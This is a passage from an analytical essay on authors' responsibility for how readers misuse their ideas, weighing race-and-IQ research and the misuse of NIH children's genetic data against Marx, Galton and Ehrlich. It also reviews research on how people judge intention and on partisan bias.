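Herrnstein and Murray could have left the genetic question out of *The Bell Curve*, since they thought the answer hardly mattered, but they included it with a caution. Scientists who study genes and behaviour have argued for decades about what authors in that position owe other people and have tried several precautions, so most of the evidence comes from genetics, though Marx faced some of the same choices.

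### Demanding more proof

In 1990 the psychologist Eric Turkheimer reviewed a book by two researchers who had asked academics why black and white Americans score differently on IQ tests. Forty-five per cent had answered that genes and environment both played a part. Turkheimer wrote that a rational scientist's scepticism must depend partly on "the consequences of being wrong". He noted that a survey of testing experts seventy-five years earlier might have reported that southern European immigrants were intellectually inferior. If anyone ever proved a race genetically inferior in intelligence, he added, the discovery would be comparable to the atomic bomb in destructiveness. He advised withholding judgement.

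This is an argument from inductive risk, and it uses the same arithmetic as York's sums about Petra. If accepting a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as failing to accept a true one, we should be more than 99 per cent sure before accepting it. The possible harm changes how much evidence we should demand, but someone who thought the claim 80 per cent likely before hearing about the harm should still think so afterwards.

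Critics often accuse Turkheimer of rejecting hereditarianism on moral grounds. Cofnas (2016), in *Science Is Not Always "Self-Correcting"*, complains that people often reject theories about group differences in advance, for openly moral reasons. Turkheimer (2026), in *The Cofnas Manifesto*, says that hereditarians hold his atomic bomb line against him as an example of this. He would choose a more measured comparison today, but he stands by the argument. He never said that people should reject hereditarianism even if it is true, only that they should be "damn sure" before accepting it.

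Turkheimer's defence is good because enough evidence could meet his standard, whereas someone who rejects a claim because it is unwelcome will reject it whatever the evidence. But withholding judgement also means not asserting the opposite. When Turkheimer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no reason to think any significant part of the gap was genetic, they needed evidence for that too, so their adoption studies matter.

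Marx owed his readers the same caution. He expected serious conflict to disappear once private property had gone. If he was wrong, a government that owned every factory would have nothing to restrain it. No industrial society had abolished private property, and his main answer to Bakunin was a prediction. He had plenty of evidence about child labour and low wages, and he could have gone on attacking them while telling readers that his prediction was a guess.

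### Murray's bet

Murray also relied on evidence he expected to arrive later. On Sam Harris's podcast in 2017, he predicted that scientists would soon understand intelligence at the level of individual genetic variants. He said he had found only seven or eight variants linked to behaviour or mental functioning when he looked in 2013, but that the count was now in the hundreds and would soon be in the thousands. He predicted that most of the picture would be filled in by 2025 and "we'll know basically what's going on". In 2018 he emailed the prediction to Turkheimer and offered to fly at his own expense in the autumn of 2025 to hear Turkheimer and his co-authors lecture on the question "Who Was More Right?"

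Turkheimer claimed victory that October in The Atlantic (2025). Murray was right about the number of variants, because a 2022 study of about three million people linked nearly 4,000 of them to years of schooling. But scientists still could not explain how such variants might make one person's IQ a few points higher than another's.

Murray said he was too busy to reply but would do so in early 2026. He did not reply in writing, but he later discussed the bet on another podcast. Turkheimer (2026) reports in *Charles Murray Replies About Our Bet* that Murray said his opponent wanted a step-by-step causal account, whereas "predictive validity is everything". He meant that researchers can add up the effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score and use it to predict a person's IQ. He conceded that such a score is still less informative than a good IQ test, but called it "pretty good"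 and said it would improve.

Turkheimer answers that the terms Murray wrote did not mention prediction. He also explains why prediction differs from understanding. In a mixed group of Japanese and Europeans, any gene that differs between the two populations will predict who eats lunch with chopsticks without causing it. Researchers can remove much of this error by comparing siblings. When they did so for schooling and cognitive ability, the scores lost up to three quarters of their predictive power. He says the scores now rarely explain more than 5 per cent of the differences between people.

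Turkheimer won the bet under the wording Murray chose. The bet concerned differences between individuals, so it doesn't settle what causes the gap between groups, but it shows the risk of relying on future discoveries. An author who expects decisive evidence within a few years can usually wait for it, and has more reason to wait if the claim could do serious harm.

### Leaving a subject alone

A higher standard of proof does little good if readers ignore it. In *Constraints on Free Inquiry* (2001), which restates an argument he first published in 1997, Kitcher describes conditions under which researchers ought not to study a question at all. He imagines a society in which one group is much worse off than others, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally unfit for desirable jobs. Few people still say so in public, but the belief survives in private. Scientists then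 propose to investigate whether it is true.

Kitcher's first two conditions are about unequal harm:

- (a) If the evidence seems to support the old belief, many people will go back to it, but evidence against it will change few minds.
- (b) The return of the belief would make the group's lives worse, for example by ending social programmes, while contrary findings would bring no notable improvement.

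The other three are about biased belief:

- (c) People give the old belief more credit than the evidence deserves.
- (d) The research will probably be indecisive, leaving the belief about 50 per cent likely to be true.
- (e) Most people will take this indecisive evidence as near proof.

If all five hold, the research will probably leave the question open while the public believes it is settled. The group could lose a great deal and gain almost nothing. Kitcher thinks researchers should then leave the question alone, because we should not do things that we expect to make badly off people worse off. He suspects that some research on race and intelligence meets the conditions. He says that since the skull-measurers of the nineteenth century, people have repeatedly accepted a scientific case for inequality until painstaking work showed how weak it was.

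He admits that the first two conditions need more evidence, and the American survey trend fits poorly with his argument. The share of white Americans who told interviewers that black people have less inborn ability kept falling after *The Bell Curve* came out. Respondents may have been hiding their views, but it is hard to use hidden views as evidence.

One objection is that the same argument could have silenced Galileo or Darwin. Kitcher replies that they opposed what nearly everyone around them believed, so nobody was biased in their favour. Researchers who claim that races differ in inborn intelligence may disagree with their colleagues, but many people outside universities are already inclined to agree with them.

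Kitcher nevertheless opposes a ban, because people would conclude that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth. He doesn't expect voluntary restraint to work either, since the people drawn to this research are the least likely to accept his account of its history. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin also warned that if conscientious researchers left the field, they would abandon it to people who think inequality is natural (Eigi 2012, *Two Millian Arguments*). Kitcher replied that nobody would take up some of the abandoned work, and that conscientious scientists could still criticise the rest.

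James Flynn's career is probably the best evidence against Kitcher's view. Flynn showed that IQ scores had risen over generations in many countries, a finding that is now one of the main reasons for doubting that genes explain gaps between groups. He says in Cato Unbound's *Arthur Jensen and John Stuart Mill* (2007) that he began studying these trends because he was arguing against Jensen. He also argues in Cato Unbound's *Rational Discussion of the Offensive is Okay* (2007) that stereotypes are older than the science and that silence would not have softened them. Kitcher could reply that findings like Flynn's only repair damage done by people like Jensen. Still, condition (b) looks doubtful if the research can produce such a strong argument for the disadvantaged group.

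Kitcher's argument also protects only people who are already badly off, so it would not have restrained Marx, who wrote on behalf of the poor. The people his followers called kulaks were often only slightly better off than their neighbours, and the danger to them came from resentment. Readers can overrate a theory that appeals to their resentments as easily as one that appeals to their prejudices.

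### Cofnas's defence of free inquiry

In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), Cofnas argues that ignoring the research could also do harm. Policies that assume the environment explains every gap may fail, and much academic work that makes the same assumption could turn out to be wrong. If scientists did find genetic differences between groups, nobody would have worked out the moral response beforehand. This applies inductive risk in the other direction, by considering the harm of wrongly dismissing a true claim.

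Cofnas opens the paper's abstract by predicting that scientists will probably identify many of the genetic variants behind individual differences in intelligence "in a very short time". Murray had made much the same forecast. Inside Higher Ed (2020) reports that the journal's editors expected objections to another of Cofnas's assumptions, that neuroscience and genetics would be unified within several years. Preparing for such discoveries is less urgent if they are unlikely to come soon.

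Larsen, De Cruz and colleagues argued in *More Than Provocative, Less Than Scientific*, a letter to the journal, that it should not have published the paper as it stood. They said scholars had discussed race and IQ continuously since 1969, so nobody was suppressing the subject. They thought most geneticists ignored it because human populations have always mixed too much to form biologically separate races, and because other research is more likely to be useful. The editors replied that some scholars defend the biological reality of races, even if many of them would deny that races differ in intelligence. They offered to print the letter if it was revised to discuss the paper rather than their decision to publish it, but Larsen and colleagues declined.

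The philosopher Mark Alfano started a petition against the paper. According to The College Fix's *Philosophy journal refuses to retract paper defending research on race and intelligence*, he objected that Cofnas had ignored lead poisoning and housing segregation. This objection weakens Cofnas's argument about failed policies. Removing lead from children's homes would help them however much genes contribute to test scores. Governments also don't need to settle what causes the gap before finding out whether a policy works. They can try it on a random sample of people, as American researchers did with work requirements for welfare.

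By March 2026, members of Ghent University, where Cofnas had a research post, had issued two statements calling on the university to rescind his appointment. Other academics published a statement in *The taboo idea you can’t discuss in academia* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) that defended his freedom to make controversial claims without endorsing those claims. Arden (2026), in *Nathan Cofnas and Belgium’s Thought-Crime Case*, reports that Belgium's equality body is preparing a criminal case against him and that he could go to prison for six months to three years.

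If Kitcher is right, a conviction would persuade many people that Cofnas had discovered something the state wanted to hide. Turkheimer suggested a better approach in Cato Unbound's *Race and IQ* (2007), where he wrote that people who promote race science are entitled to free inquiry and expression but deserve the "vigorous disapprobation" they often receive.

### Warnings and explanations

The Social Science Genetic Association Consortium publishes a long, plain-language list of frequently asked questions (FAQs) with its major papers, including the 2018 study of educational attainment that the Buffalo attacker cited. In the FAQs, the team explains that there is no gene for education, that a genetic score cannot predict how a particular child will do, and that no policy lessons follow from the research. Other genetics teams publish similar documents, and in 2021 a group of researchers set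 up a public collection of them.

The attacker used the study anyway, but we can't conclude much about FAQs from one failure. They are probably most useful to journalists and teachers who want to get the science right, and if an FAQ prevented a misleading headline, nobody would notice.

Within weeks of the attack in May 2022, Robbee Wedow, one of the study's lead authors, and two colleagues argued in Scientific American that scientists must consider the risk of racist misuse. In Nature that October, the geneticist Jedidiah Carlson and three colleagues urged researchers to plan for misuse when presenting their results, and asked publishers and funders to help. Carlson had good reason to think such misuse was foreseeable. In 2020 he and Kelley Harris had studied the Twitter audiences of 1,800 biology papers. For about a tenth of the papers, more than 5 per cent of the audience had links to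 white nationalist communities.

Research ethics boards in the United States cannot easily think through the consequences of research on scientists' behalf, because under federal rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among a study's risks. This supports Douglas's point that nobody else does scientists' share of thinking about consequences.

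Some researchers reject the criticism altogether. *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) discusses a reply by Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues, who compare blaming such research for the Buffalo murders with demanding that governments outlaw chemistry. That would be a fair answer to someone who wanted to ban genetics, but Wedow and Carlson were asking for precautions like those already used with chemicals. Chemists label dangerous bottles, and many governments restrict who may buy the ingredients of explosives.

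Experiments on readers have mostly tested news stories and school lessons, not FAQs. In 2013 the sociologist Jo Phelan and colleagues reported an experiment with 559 American adults. Those who read a news story about a racial difference in the genetic risk of heart attacks came away believing more strongly in essential differences between races than people who had read nothing, and about as strongly as people who had read a story presenting race as a genetic reality. The heart attack story was not about intelligence, so readers had extended it to matters it did not cover. This somewhat supports Kitcher's claim that people read more into such evidence than it contains.

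Teaching seems to help. In classroom experiments, Brian Donovan and colleagues taught school students how much people vary genetically within each race and how little races differ on average. The lessons weakened the students' belief that races are genetically distinct kinds of people. But these students had a teacher and several compulsory lessons. Reading an FAQ is voluntary, and the people who most need it are probably the least likely to read it.

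Readers often ignore warnings in books, too. Herrnstein and Murray wrote that they were "resolutely agnostic" right next to the claim this qualified, yet many admirers and critics ignored it. Marx and Engels added their caution about the ten measures in the *Manifesto* 24 years after first publishing them, and the Bolsheviks carried out several of the measures anyway. A warning probably works best in the same sentence as the claim, so that readers cannot quote the claim without it.

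### Controlling access

Scientists who publish data can also decide who gets to use them. The consortium behind the 2018 study requires anyone who downloads its results to promise not to compare ancestry groups. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has found that such promises restrain only people who intend to keep them.

*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), a New York Times investigation, describes the misuse of data from two studies of children's brains: the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, with more than 11,000 children, and a Philadelphia study of about 9,500. The NIH released the data only to senior researchers who had their institution's approval and explained their plans. A group that wanted to study race and intelligence did not qualify, but one of its members,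 Bryan Pesta, was a professor of management at Cleveland State University.

In 2018 Pesta applied for the Philadelphia data, saying he was studying brain size and ability in men and women. John Fuerst, a graduate student in the group, had told him in an email that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race. Another member suggested disguising further requests in ordinary medical terms. In 2019 the group published a paper claiming that people of mixed race with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably because of their genes.

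The NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the data and opened an investigation. About a year later, while the investigation was still going on, the NIH approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and the university fired him the following year. He told investigators that he had destroyed the data but could not say for certain whether Fuerst had a copy. Pesta denies misleading the NIH and says his research was sound.

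McIntire counts at least 16 papers from the group. Racist posts drawing on them have had millions of views, and ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of them. *Studying Correlations between Genetic Variation and Test Score Gaps*, edited by Connor and Fuerst (2024), collects many of the group's papers and opens with Cofnas's defence of free inquiry. The editors recommend an "open and uncensored approach" to science, which is hard to reconcile with the emails about how to get the data.

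The scientists who run the ABCD Study dispute part of the report. In *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth*, they say that Pesta published no articles using their data, although the person he shared the data with posted material online, and that nobody obtained the children's names or other identifying details. They had alerted the NIH and journal editors and published guidelines for responsible use. They had not publicised the misuse, because they did not want to amplify false claims and much of the material had appeared in places with few readers.

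That last reason is hard to accept, since one post citing the study had 670,000 views. Several families told the newspaper that they would never have taken part if they had known how people could use the data. Some of the children are now adults, and the study leaders' silence left them unable to decide whether to stay in the study. In the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, the leaders explain that they had feared causing needless distress. The letter also describes new rules that require researchers to complete training, keep the data on secure computers and have no record of misconduct.

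The new rules should make the same trick harder. But the ABCD Study scientists accept that controlling access cannot stop people from misinterpreting data, and any approved user can still publish a bad paper. Access rules also let institutions punish deception without judging ideas, an advantage that Kitcher's argument overlooks. Pesta sued his university, claiming to be a victim of cancel culture. A federal judge ruled that it had fired him for misconduct with the data, not for the content of his research, and an appeals court agreed. But the NIH also discourages research that could stigmatise a group, which does require judging ideas. In a 2024 law review article, the lawyer Adam Candeub compared that policy to the persecution of Galileo.

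An author of a book cannot do any of this. Nobody has to apply for permission to read *Capital* or *The Bell Curve*.

### Disowning misuse

Once a misuse is public, an author can at least call it a misuse. The geneticist David Reich did so in a 2018 New York Times article. He argued that scientists should be open to finding average genetic differences between populations, but he also condemned writers who used academics' reluctance to discuss the subject as cover for "hateful ideas and old racist canards".

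In 2026 the blogger Richard Hanania used Reich's work to argue that race science had won. Turkheimer (2026) writes in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence* that Hanania quoted part of Reich's criticism, left out the harshest words, and suggested that Reich was too worried about his reputation to say what he really thought. Turkheimer accuses Cofnas of similarly treating Murray's expressions of uncertainty as timidity. If readers take every denial as a sign of secret agreement, an author cannot say anything that would change their minds.

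A disavowal can still help other readers, particularly if it is specific. In 2025 Pesta, Fuerst and a colleague wrote that Turkheimer had once "urged" scientists to reanalyse twin studies by race. In *Scarr-Rowe is Not About Race*, Turkheimer (2026) printed the full passage, which said that such analyses had become possible and then warned against filling the field with them without any theory of how people develop. Readers can compare the two versions and see what the quotation left out, without having to trust Turkheimer's account of his motives.

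Murray went through the Southern Poverty Law Center's entry on him line by line, and he could do the same with a white nationalist's summary of *The Bell Curve*. But to answer people who quote his sentence on genes accurately, he would have to defend it or withdraw it. He also cannot disown cuts in cash welfare, because he wanted them.

The ABCD Study's leaders were right that a rebuttal can bring an obscure claim to more people's attention. So the duty to disown a misuse seems strongest when many people have already seen it, and when the people misusing the work are relying on the author's name.

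Marx disowned some of his followers, most famously by saying that he was not a Marxist, but often in private. In a letter to Vera Zasulich, he contradicted the Russian Marxists who cited him as their authority on the village commune, but told her he could not give her an answer for publication. A short newspaper article making the same point would have been more useful.

After an author dies, this work falls to other people, who may have their own purposes. Engels corrected some misreadings of Marx, while Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche used her control of her brother's papers to promote a version of him that suited her. Even an honest editor can show only what an author wrote, not what he would have thought of later events. In the Soviet Union, honest editing was also dangerous. David Riazanov, who ran the Marx–Engels Institute in Moscow, published Marx's drafts of the letter to Zasulich in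 1924. Stalin's police arrested him in 1931 and shot him in 1938.

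## Should credit and blame follow the same rule?

People who blame authors for the harm readers do with their ideas seldom ask whether those authors deserve credit for the good. In November 1918 the German Social Democrats, who had a Marxist programme, gave women the vote and announced the eight-hour day. If Marx shares the blame for the Soviet camps because the people who ran them had learned from him, it seems he should also share the credit for the eight-hour day.

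Excuses should also apply to both credit and blame. If Marx is not to blame for the camps because other people chose to build them, Murray is not to blame for the cuts in cash welfare, because Congress voted for them. By the same reasoning, Murray's admirers can't credit him with the rise in single mothers' employment, and nobody can praise Marx for Soviet schools and clinics.

This argument doesn't establish which rule is right. Someone could consistently hold that authors deserve neither credit nor blame for what their readers do. But it does mean that credit and blame require the same standard of evidence. The British Parliament limited women and children in textile mills to a ten-hour day in 1847, before the *Communist Manifesto* came out, and France, which had no Marxist government, adopted the eight-hour day soon after Germany did. Marx may have made little difference to working hours,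 just as Russia might have had a dictatorship without him.

### Galton and Ehrlich

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* (2023), the American blogger Scott Alexander describes what he sees as a glaring double standard. Francis Galton (1822–1911), the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics", mostly wanted gifted people to have more children. American states later forcibly sterilised between 60,000 and 150,000 people, including Carrie Buck, who had made her school's honour roll before officials declared her mentally unfit. The Nazis killed about 300,000 disabled and mentally ill people.

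Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) was a Stanford biologist whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine. In it, he said the United States should have encouraged India to sterilise every man with three or more children and offered helicopters and surgical instruments to help. He called this "coercion in a good cause". In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, and over roughly two years the authorities sterilised about eight million people. Officials withheld salaries, driving licences and free hospital treatment from people who had no sterilisation certificate.

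Alexander concludes that Galton's ideas led to several hundred thousand forced sterilisations "without his support or consent", while Ehrlich's led to several million "with his full support and consent". Yet University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020, while Ehrlich won major prizes and became a Fellow of the Royal Society.

The contrast is less sharp than Alexander makes it. In *Memories of My Life* (1908), Galton wrote that "stern compulsion ought to be exerted" to stop people with serious mental illness or disability, habitual criminals and paupers from reproducing freely. He suggested "seclusion" or methods not yet devised. He did not mention sterilisation, which Indiana had become the first American state to legislate for in 1907, but he plainly accepted coercion. Alexander admits in a footnote that he is no expert on Galton.

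Ehrlich's influence on India is also uncertain. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and President Johnson was already using food aid to press for population control before *The Population Bomb* appeared. Gulati's *Emergency! Emergency!* (2026) traces the groundwork for the campaign to demographers at Princeton. Ehrlich can't call the campaign a distortion of his ideas, because he openly recommended something very like it, but that doesn't show that his book caused it.

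Eugenicists also rank people by how desirable their children would be, which many people find offensive even when nobody is forced to do anything. A campaign to slow population growth by encouraging smaller families need not rank anyone, so the difference in reputation may not come entirely from hypocrisy about sterilisation.

Most of Alexander's argument is a dialogue. Adraste wants to keep eugenics taboo because people have already turned Galton's proposals into atrocities. Beroe answers that environmentalism should then be ten times as discredited. Adraste says that environmentalism has also done a lot of good, and Beroe replies that both movements contain good and evil ideas, and that the evil ones don't discredit the good ones. By that reasoning, the famines do not discredit Marx's reports on child labour. Adraste also points out that communists who received absolute power have abused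 it, which is a good reason not to give it to another communist. Alexander endorses only Beroe's closing point, that an atrocity should rarely make us suppress speech or belief.

In a footnote, a third character, Coria, argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong, since he had good reason to expect a catastrophe. She compares him to someone who hugs a friend and unknowingly bursts an aneurysm. Alexander rejects her conclusion but admits the problem bothers him. The comparison seems poor, because the person hugging had no reason to expect any harm, while forced sterilisation harms people even if the forecast is right. Anyone who accepts Coria's argument would also have to excuse revolutionaries who sincerely believed violence would lead to a better society.

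Opinion about Ehrlich has become more mixed since he died in March 2026. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Dorling also credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception available worldwide. He is at least consistent, applying the same loose idea of encouragement to the good and the harm. A tribute that November in a leading American scientific journal was gentler. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complains that the tribute spent one paragraph on the book and left out Ehrlich's support for coercion.

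### Reasons to treat them differently

Most people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to provide an equal benefit. A surgeon may not kill one patient to use the organs to save two others, and someone who rescues a child from a river doesn't earn the right to drown another one later. On this view, Marx could deserve full credit for the eight-hour day, and that credit would not cancel any blame he bears for the camps. We can use the same kind of evidence to trace good and bad effects back to an author without letting the good offset the bad.

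Carelessness can also be enough for blame, but praise seems to require that the person was aiming at something good, or at least cared about it. If a man carelessly leaves a gate open and a toddler wanders into the road, the man is to blame. If a toddler escapes from a burning garden through the same gate, the man deserves no praise, because he wasn't trying to help anyone.

We can require good intentions for praise but not for blame and still treat Marx and Murray alike. Marx wanted shorter working hours and thought reforms were worth winning, so he could deserve some praise for them if he helped bring them about. He could also deserve blame for a dictatorship he never wanted if he carelessly ignored warnings. Murray said he wanted poor people to be better off, so he could deserve praise for the gains of mothers who found jobs. He could also deserve blame for the hardship of other mothers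 if he should have expected it.

### The chairman who didn't care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed that people's judgements about intention are lopsided too. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), he describes giving 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make money. The company goes ahead, and the environment suffers. About half the stories had "help" in place of "harm", and in these the environment benefited.

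Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill. In one version the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other it moves them out of it. The lieutenant knows this and doesn't care. Each person read only one version.

| Story | People asked | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman and the environment | 78 | 82% | 23% |
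| Lieutenant and the soldiers | 42 | 77% | 30% |

On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. In *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, Adam Feltz divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, who are among the sceptics, think people say "intentionally" to convey that the chairman is to blame, since saying he harmed the environment unintentionally would sound like an excuse.

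Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, gives a reason to think that the asymmetry is part of the concept of intentional action. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule breaks it intentionally, whether or not they wanted to, but they obey a rule intentionally only if it guides what they do. For example, a driver who knowingly goes at fifty through a village breaks the speed limit intentionally, but one who keeps to the limit only because they are stuck behind a tractor isn't intentionally obeying it. Knobe told Yale Scientific that people compare the chairman's indifference with different expectations in the two stories. We expect people to be reluctant to do harm and glad to do good, so his indifference is shocking in one story because he isn't reluctant and in the other because he isn't glad.

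Holton's explanation is convincing, and it means that people who judge the chairman this way need not be confused. The mistake is to infer from "he did it intentionally", in this broad sense, that he was after the result. Murray could foresee that some families would lose their benefits and not find work. Many people would therefore say that he hurt them intentionally, but it would not follow that he wanted them to suffer. The experiment fits Marx less well, because he did not know that his ideas would lead to camps and never said that he didn't care.

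Knobe's finding also means that two people could agree on everything an author knew and still disagree about whether the author acted intentionally, because they disagree about whether the outcome was bad. On welfare, that judgment depends heavily on their politics.

### Bias on both sides

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, the psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues (2018) combined 51 experiments involving 18,815 participants to test whether American liberals or conservatives are more biased. In each experiment, people judged almost identical information that either suited their politics or did not. In a well-known example from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers swapped the results but kept the methods the same, and people rated the studies higher when they liked the findings. In another, Democrats and Republicans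 preferred a welfare policy when told that their own party backed it.

Ditto and colleagues measured the bias as a correlation, where 0 means that politics made no difference and 1 is the largest possible effect. The average was 0.245, equivalent to about half a standard deviation. Professors' ratings of Murray's speech moved to the right by roughly the same amount when they knew he had given it.

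| Group | Average bias | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |

The average difference within studies was 0.009, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55). But the results varied a great deal between experiments, and in some, one side was clearly more biased than the other. Ditto and colleagues found no significant sign that the difference depended on the topic, though they had only a few studies of each topic.

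The main criticism came from Baron and Jost (2019), who argued in *False Equivalence* that researchers had picked topics and materials in ways that tended to avoid differences between the two sides. They also thought that much of the supposed bias was rational. Someone who has read twenty good studies showing that the death penalty doesn't deter murder can reasonably suspect a fault in one that shows it does.

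In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that the studies covered most of the big American political arguments, and that few of the experimenters had set out to compare liberals with conservatives. Ditto's team had also left out studies that asked only for people's general opinions, and kept those that asked about the quality of the information itself. Someone who judges evidence only by whether it fits their beliefs could never discover they were wrong.

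That is a good reply to the extreme case, but prior knowledge can reasonably make a surprising study look a little less reliable, so some of the 0.245 may not be bias. The comparison between the two sides also depends on the choice of topics. Still, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* gives neither side much reason to assume that it is the impartial one, though both tend to. In a separate survey of 951 people, Democrats and Republicans each thought the average member of the other party was more biased.

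None of the 51 experiments was about Marx, Murray or the blame that authors deserve, and all the participants were American. If people treat these cases as they treat studies of the death penalty, those on the left will be quicker to believe that Stalin distorted Marx than that racists distort Murray, and those on the right will do the opposite. A reader can check for this bias by writing out the excuse without the name: the author didn't want this, the people who did it had their own reasons, and they ignored what he wrote. Someone who accepts this excuse for one man and not the other should be able to point to a difference in the evidence.

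### Differences that count

There are real differences between the cases, and a fair judge can use them without favouring either side.

| Difference | Marx | Murray | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Millions of deaths under governments that claimed to follow him | Hardship for some poor families, and perhaps encouragement to racists | How much care the author owed, if he could foresee harm of that kind |
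| Kind of writing | A programme for revolution, as well as history and economics | Claims about data, as well as advice to cut programmes | Whether the text recommended the use |
| Time from book to use | 69 years from the *Manifesto* to the Bolshevik seizure of power | 12 years from *Losing Ground* to the welfare law | How much the author could foresee |
| Chance to answer | Died 34 years before the Bolsheviks took power | Still alive | Whether the author could correct or disown a use |

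The scale of the harm counts against Marx only as far as he could have foreseen it, because otherwise we would be blaming him for bad luck. But anyone who recommends overthrowing a society by force should expect that mistakes could kill many people, and so owes readers more caution than someone who recommends changing a welfare benefit.

Marx's and Murray's writings differ less in kind than they seem to, because both men wrote analysis and political programmes. Most of *Capital* is analysis, and Murray's call to abolish welfare was as much a programme as anything in the *Manifesto*, though he wanted legislators to enact it. Comparing the *Manifesto* with Murray's policy proposals, and *Capital* with his chapters on test scores, is fairer than calling one man a revolutionary and the other a scientist.

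A long gap between an idea's publication and its use gives more people the chance to intervene and makes particular events harder to predict. The gap matters less when followers carry out an explicit recommendation. The Bolsheviks nationalised the land 69 years after Marx and Engels proposed it, and the delay doesn't make the policy any less Marx and Engels's idea.

The longer authors live, the more chances they have to repair or worsen the effects of their ideas. Ehrlich lived for almost fifty years after India's emergency ended, and in 2015 he said that his language in *The Population Bomb* had not been too apocalyptic. Murray still discusses his critics on podcasts, as Turkheimer reported in September 2026, so we can judge what he says now as well as what he wrote in 1994. Marx never had the chance to disown Stalin, but he lived for ten years after Bakunin's warning and left his reply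 to it in a notebook.
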